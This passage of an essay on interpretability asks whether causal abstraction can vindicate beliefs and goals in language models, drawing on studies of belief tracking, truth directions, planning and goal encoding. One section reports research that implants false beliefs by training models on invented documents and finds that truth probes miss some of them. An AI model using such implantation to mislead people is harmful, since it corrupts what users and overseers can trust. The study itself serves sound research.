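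The difficulty arises when the algorithms give incompatible accounts of the same mechanism. The algorithm with two "and" steps and the one with a single "or" step lead to different predictions about damage. When the second and third pairs both match, the first algorithm can still answer correctly after losing its result for the first and second pairs. The second algorithm has no such backup, because it combines the first and third pairs into a single result. An explanation that can't distinguish the two algorithms may still predict the effects of swaps, but it doesn't identify how the network works.

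### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This rules out the lookup table and was enough to distinguish the two algorithms in the small networks.

But we would need independent evidence that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that we can't easily get it from causal abstraction, because we have to assume an answer to run any version of the test. They leaned toward linear representation in the Pythia model because the rotation's score rose with the model's ability, but they couldn't turn this intuition into an argument. There are also known exceptions to linear representation. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. If a linear search fails to find such a variable, that is little evidence about whether the network uses it.

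A second response is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. With 1,000 inputs, the lookup table needs an entry for each of 999,000 mixed pairs, while the rotation that divided 16 neurons between Left and Right had only 64 adjustable angles. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to find information in a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so some researchers measured how well it memorized arbitrary labels, and others reported its accuracy together with its complexity. They never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so for alignment maps either.

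Counting the complexity of the map between a network and an algorithm does the most to support the claim that the algorithm reduces to the network. Any derivation of the algorithm uses both the network and the map, and a simple map is a sign that the network contributes most of the result. Even without a precise measure of each contribution, we can see that the network contributes more when the map is a rotation than when it is a table of a million answers.

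It does much less for vindication. In the gender and verbs example, the parasite feature needed just one angle, so hardly any penalty would exclude it. To show that a variable is a real cause in the network's ordinary operation, we need evidence that doesn't come from fitting the map. We can check whether the direction that drives the output already varies with the variable on ordinary inputs, whether removing that direction harms the task, and whether the same kind of map could produce effects we know to be false.

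The evidence for Left in the equality network is stronger on this point than the evidence for the carry variable. Changing Left should make the answer yes when the right pair matches and no when it doesn't, so a direction that only pushed the answer toward yes would fail. I therefore think the evidence for Left is still valid, but the addition experiment is a reason to run these checks before treating the question as settled.

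### Asking for predictions

A third response is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and the flexible map's score did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100 percent, and the rotation did fairly well.

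This is a good way to rescue license, since we usually want to use an explanation on inputs we haven't tried. It also lets us keep flexible maps when a variable may have a non-linear form. But success on new inputs doesn't guarantee vindication. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that made the subject of a review control its sentiment, so that swapping in an entertainment word pushed Llama toward "positive" and a food word pushed it toward "negative". The map also worked on nouns and adjectives it hadn't been trained on, and made the chosen label 37 times as likely relative to the other. Parasite features can generalize because both of their directions are real features of the model, even though the connection between them is false.

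It is therefore better to predict what the network does without intervention. In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues located variables that play a causal role in how language models do certain tasks, then used them to predict whether the models would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. These predictions were more reliable than predictions from internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. This result supports a stronger license than a high IIA does, because it covers the model's ordinary behavior as well as its response to swaps. It also gives some support to vindication, since a connection that exists only during a swap shouldn't help predict ordinary answers.

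A fourth response is to accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. Geiger and colleagues already allow that a system may implement an algorithm that explains little. On this permissive view, a network may implement every algorithm for its task, and we should ask which of these algorithms helps us predict and control it. Geiger and colleagues suggest studying these questions in connection with generalization and prediction, which fits the results with new names.

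On the permissive view, license does not depend on implementation, so we can use an algorithm that makes good predictions without claiming that it is the only one the network implements. But reduction would be nearly automatic and usually uninformative. Implementation could no longer vindicate an algorithm, because it would not distinguish the network's real mechanism from a lookup table in the map.

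Geiger and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of the permissive view. Philosophers often hold that an internal state represents something partly because of the role it plays in a system's computations. Counting more computations as implemented by a system may therefore require us to count more things as represented by it. An untrained Pythia model would then represent who gave the mango to whom, at least for the names used to train the map, even though it can't use that information to finish the sentence.

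## Language models: could beliefs and goals be vindicated?

People often explain what a chatbot does by its beliefs and goals, saying that it thinks a store is closed on Sundays or that it is trying to fix a bug. These are high-level explanations too, and we can ask whether any variables inside the language model behave as beliefs and goals should. Researchers have already tested a causal model that includes the beliefs of characters in a story, but not the language model's own beliefs.

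### What Bob believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 short stories about people filling containers. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", because he neither filled the cup nor saw Carla fill it. The model answered about 95 percent of such questions correctly.

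The proposed algorithm tracks order by labeling Bob, the bottle and the beer "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee "second". It stores each drink's label together with the labels of its character and container. For a question about Carla and the cup, it finds the drink stored with "second, second" and retrieves that drink's label, which is also "second". It then uses this label, like a pointer in a computer's memory, to look up the drink itself, "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

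To test the last step, they used a source story with the order reversed, so that Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle. The question is again about Carla's cup, so the answer is now "tea" and its label is "first". Copying the label into the run on the original story should make the model answer "beer", the first drink in that story, although "beer" is the answer to neither question. Copying the drink instead should make it answer "tea". When the activations at the last token of the prompt were copied, the answer changed to "beer" in layers 34 to 52 and to "tea" after layer 56. The model therefore seems to replace the label with the drink between layers 52 and 56.

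The algorithm also predicts that one kind of swap should have no effect. The model copies the labels of the characters and containers both to the drink words in the story and to the end of the prompt. Swapping the labels at their source changes both copies together, so they still match and the answer should stay the same, which it did. When Prakash and colleagues held the activations at the drink words fixed, so that only the copy at the end of the prompt changed, the model named the wrong drink, as predicted.

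Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, built from a few templates, that the model already answered correctly. The researchers could repeat only some of the tests on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories, and they call that evidence preliminary.

Nothing in the algorithm so far requires the notion of belief, since it would work as well for the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Nobody in these stories refills a container, so a character's belief is either true or absent. A further experiment comes closer to belief. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee", although the cup contains coffee either way. Copying the activations of the sentences about who can see whom produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question produced it after layer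 31. In the layers between, the change required copying both, which suggests that a third lookback connects them.

The model therefore has internal states that distinguish what Bob believes from what is in the cup. But the prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would apply this rule if the prompt omitted it.

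### Having a belief

Someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* knows that Romeo believes Juliet is dead, but doesn't believe it themselves. Similarly, a variable for Bob's belief is part of the model's account of Bob. The model may also need its own beliefs about what the story says, but these experiments don't test for them. Prakash and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of human-like intentions.

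Some researchers doubt that a language model could have beliefs, because it only predicts text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet people evolved to keep track of the truth, at least about some things, because doing so helped them reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text.

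To count an internal state as a belief, we need to know that it represents something. Geiger and colleagues summarize Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for representation. The state must carry information about some property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

*Use and usability* (2026) gives an example of why representing something takes more than carrying information about it. Someone wearing prisms that shift the view sideways may reach to the left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, since each position still produces its own internal state. If representing meant only carrying information, we couldn't say that the wearer has the position wrong.

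Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief in particular, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: if the model accepts "Paris is in France", it rejects "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
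- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in deciding what to write.

To illustrate use, they describe a prompt that offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose an experimenter changes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. The model should then recommend the newspaper. If it recommended the apple, we would suspect the intervention had merely damaged the model.

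### Directions for truth

The obvious candidate for a belief state is a truth direction, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Early probes for truth were accurate but not coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

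Newer directions do much better. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction that researchers fitted once, on statements about cities and translations and their negations, and then applied to 15 models. In the median model, a true statement scored higher than a false one 96 percent of the time. Some of these models had learned one of four competing accounts of the world. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating a claim from the model's own account lowered the claim's score, and negating claims from the other three accounts raised their scores. The direction is less reliable for judging statements one at a time. When the threshold was set so that only 1 percent of false statements passed, about half of the true ones passed.

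The evidence for uniformity is mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results for Llama 2 with what a classifier could achieve from the wording alone. A direction trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified Spanish–English translations with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 49 percent from wording. But a direction trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7 percent on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7 percent score is far worse than guessing, as we would expect if the direction tracks whether the first number is larger, since that makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

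Language models may also represent truth in a more complicated form than a single direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has a consistent truth direction, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for a cone of directions that all strengthen the model's tendency to treat a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept a cone, because their uniformity criterion requires only that the same method of reading the state work everywhere.

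Even a uniform direction might track something other than what the model believes, such as whether a statement is widely accepted. Truth and wide acceptance coincide for most statements researchers can check. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence that models separate the two, because a direction for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. It also notes that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

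In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They either told the model this in a prompt, edited particular weights, or trained it on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. They then gave the model tasks that depend on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

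The trained model used the false temperature in such tasks and usually defended it when a second model pointed out contradictions. The prompted model also used it but often gave it up under pressure. However, an ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true in both models. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even though the model readily abandons it, which is a good reason not to treat the probe's output as a measure of belief.

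Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have picked up a side effect of the invented documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

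These experiments changed the weights rather than a single variable, so they only indirectly test whether the model uses that variable. In a more direct test, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a truth direction and checked whether the model's verdict on a statement changed between "true" and "false". The results show that the direction affects verdicts, but a belief should also affect advice, plans and estimates, as in the umbrella example.

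### Why error needs an imperfect fit

Causal abstraction makes it hard to say what is wrong with the network's representation of the false cake temperature, even though it looks like a clear case of misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues use the equality task to explain why. Suppose a network almost implements the circuit with Left, Right and Answer, but when the right-hand pair is a square next to a diamond, it enters the state it normally has for a matching pair and gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the square and the diamond as the same.

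We can replace Right with a variable that is 1 for matching pairs and also for a square next to a diamond. The new circuit fits the network perfectly. But under this circuit, the internal state is correct, because it stands for "matching, or a square next to a diamond", and the input fits that description. The answer is still wrong for the task, but no internal state is in error. We could remove every other internal error by adding each exception to the variable's definition.

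So the network misrepresents something only relative to the simpler circuit, which matches it only approximately. To keep the idea of error, we need a reason to prefer an approximate abstraction to an exact one. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simpler circuit may lead to better predictions, or a larger system may treat the wrong answers as mistakes and correct them, moving the network toward the simpler circuit over time. Jerry Fodor had discussed much the same difficulty for minds, where it is known as the disjunction problem. If cows on dark nights sometimes make us think "horse", we need to explain why the thought doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night".

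If a network fits the simple circuit exactly, an experimenter can also create an error in it by forcing Right to 0 when the right-hand objects match. This technically satisfies Harding's criterion. But it accounts only for errors that someone causes from outside, and we usually want beliefs to explain the mistakes a system makes by itself.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion altogether, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That is reasonable for representations in general, but belief is a special case because false beliefs explain so much behavior. For example, someone who looks for milk in an empty fridge probably does so because they believe there is milk in it.

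We have good reason to say that the model treats the cake claim as true because it learned from false documents. This account is simpler than defining the model's internal state as "true, or about baking cakes at 450°F", which would remove the error, and it also predicts the smart oven code and the maintenance budget. We should therefore not aim for perfect interchange intervention accuracy when testing a belief variable. The variable should have exceptions, and these should look like mistakes, with causes such as misleading evidence and consequences that would make sense if the mistaken claim were true.

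### Planning ahead

A goal also has to be more than information about what will happen next. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word. The line normally ended with "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish planning from improvisation, in which a model writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

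The change from "rabbit" to "habit" suggests two levels of goal, producing a rhyme and using a particular word to do so, because the output still rhymed after the word changed. However, "habit" was active from the start, so the model didn't have to find a new rhyming word.

If the model plans, the intended rhyme should also influence the words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this influence backward planning and calls the earlier encoding of the rhyme forward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested for backward planning by steering models toward another rhyme. This changed the words before the rhyme more than random variation did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

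Language models often encode information about a coming word without using it to plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme in a couplet from the activations at the line break, and these worked well in large models from three families. They then replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63 percent of the completed lines followed the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, because those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. By Harding's criteria, the state at the line break carries information about the rhyme in all three models, but only Gemma uses it.

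In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary goal. They count a state as a goal only if it forms before the action, allows different means, and lasts until the action is finished. Their prompts listed several steps for a program, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found 122 attention heads whose outputs carried the next step. When they copied these outputs from the model's run on a Python program into its run on a C++ program, the model usually started the same step in C++ with different code, so the copied state specifies the step but not the code for it.

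Removing these heads' access to the instructions hardly affected the model's work, but removing access for a wider set of 250 heads did affect it. The smaller set can carry the goal, but other heads can too. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and does whatever remains. It doesn't seem to hold the goal in one continuing state.

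This goal comes from the user, so we have to separate representing a request from pursuing it, just as we separated Bob's belief from the model's own. The distinction is less of a problem here because the representation does drive the model's behavior. A more serious problem is that models of the size in this study did not reliably overcome unexpected obstacles, whereas people who want to get into a locked house try the back door.

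Game-playing networks allow a cleaner test, since we know which moves are good. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes interventions on a network's internal plan that made it follow a worse route than usual. The researchers also designed levels to test whether an intervention could make the network play optimally when it otherwise wouldn't. Success on these levels would be harder to explain as damage to the network, since random damage rarely improves play.

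### Changing a belief and a goal together

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a principle on which a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This makes it hard to identify a system's beliefs or its desires separately. An agent that opens the left drawer may want a key and believe that the key is there, or want a map and believe that the map is there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this problem by reading an agent's internal map of its surroundings and judging its moves against that map. A move that looks pointless may make sense given how the agent represents its surroundings.

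A decisive test would change both variables. Suppose that one drawer contains a key and the other a map, and that we think we have found an agent's belief about where the key is and its goal. Belief-desire psychology predicts these actions:

| | Goal: get the key | Goal: get the map |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: the key is on the left | opens left | opens right |
| Belief: the key is on the right | opens right | opens left |

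In the base run, the agent wants the key and believes it is in the left drawer. In the source run, the agent wants the map and believes the key is in the right drawer. It opens the left drawer in both runs. If we copy only the belief or only the goal from the source run into the base run, the agent should open the right drawer. If we copy both, it should open the left one.

As with Left and Right in the equality circuit, this pattern rules out variables that only shift the result in one direction. That makes a simple parasite feature less likely, but we would still have to restrict the alignment map.

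We can't tell from the table which variable is the belief, because the same four actions would fit if we exchanged the labels. To tell them apart, we have to look at what changes each variable and what else it affects. Showing the agent that the left drawer is empty should change the belief but not the goal, while a new instruction should do the reverse. The belief should also affect what an honest agent answers when someone asks where the key is. And it should combine with goals we didn't use to find the variable, such as hiding the key from somebody else.

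Existing experiments cover parts of this test. A language model trained on the board game Othello has an internal record of the board. Chalmers reports that when a black tile in this record is changed to white, the model makes moves that suit the changed board. This changes something like a belief while the task stays the same. Sen Sharma and colleagues changed something like a goal while the program so far stayed the same. Their account also suggests how to combine the two, since the model's record of its progress works much like a belief. If we changed that record to show the palindrome check as finished, the model should skip it. If we also changed the goal to a step that the model had completed but the altered record showed as unfinished, the model should repeat that step.

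### Four views of the result

Fodor's realism most nearly implies that an agent that passed the whole test would have beliefs and goals. Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behavior, and that having one requires an inner representation of what it is about. A successful abstraction would find such states and show that they cause actions in the right pattern, which would fully vindicate beliefs and goals. Fodor also expected thoughts to have reusable parts, so that anyone who can think that Bob filled the bottle can also think that Carla did. The labels "first" and "second" in the story model are encouraging evidence of such parts, because they work for any character and any drink.

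If nobody could find separate variables for beliefs and goals in a system, using any reasonable map, a realist such as Fodor would have to say that the system lacks them, however sensibly it behaves. But people can disagree about which maps are reasonable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) deny that a network has one true decomposition and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control.

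To take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably works, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters to Dennett, even if no internal variable matches them. One of his examples is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no part of the program contains that rule. This description would still hold if researchers looked for a matching variable and failed to find one, as long as it still predicted the program's moves. Finding one would help to explain why the stance works, and might let researchers predict when it will stop working.

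A language model's behavior may not be enough to settle what it believes, which is a problem for Dennett. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect its winnings and may have no use for money. Most of its behavior is text, and it can produce the same text for different reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model, and they admit that their standard of uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts that need no inner representations.

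Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland regard belief and desire as crude terms from an outdated theory, which a better science may replace. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon offer one argument for this view. If a neural network stores everything it knows across the same weights and units, they argue, no separate state can be the belief that caused a particular action. A successful causal abstraction of a network would answer this argument for that network, because variables can share all their neurons and we can still intervene on each one separately, as with Left and Right.

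Eliminativists could reply that such variables are too neat, and that most of what a model does is more like the gravity example. That model uses the inverse cube law in one context and rejects it in another, so describing which contexts activate which response is more informative than saying whether the model believes the law. But a failed abstraction wouldn't establish eliminativism by itself. The eliminativists' replacement would also have to predict behavior that the belief-desire model gets wrong.

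Chalmers takes a position between realism and eliminativism. He calls beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a proposition, such as "it is raining". Propositional interpretability means explaining AI systems in terms of these attitudes. The attitude matters as well as the proposition, since a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants a war. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. Its reading of 60 degrees is something like a belief, and its setting of 70 degrees is something like a goal.

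On this view, success would supply entries for what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes, such as "goal: get the key" or "judgment, 80 percent sure: the key is on the left". Failure would be a reason to engineer and test better categories, though Chalmers doubts that we could explain AI systems without anything like goals and models of the world. The main practical obstacle to building a log is that most current methods look for one chosen proposition at a time, whereas a log would have to include attitudes nobody had thought to look for.

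Even a complete success might not determine what the attitudes are about. Philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam hold that this depends partly on the environment. On a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition, a copy of our model trained on the same text would have the same weights and pass the same interchange interventions. Yet on Putnam's view, its beliefs about "water" would be about the other liquid. Chalmers suggests either including the environment in the interpretation or describing the content more modestly, as "the clear liquid around here". The second option needs only the network and would usually be enough to predict what the model will do.
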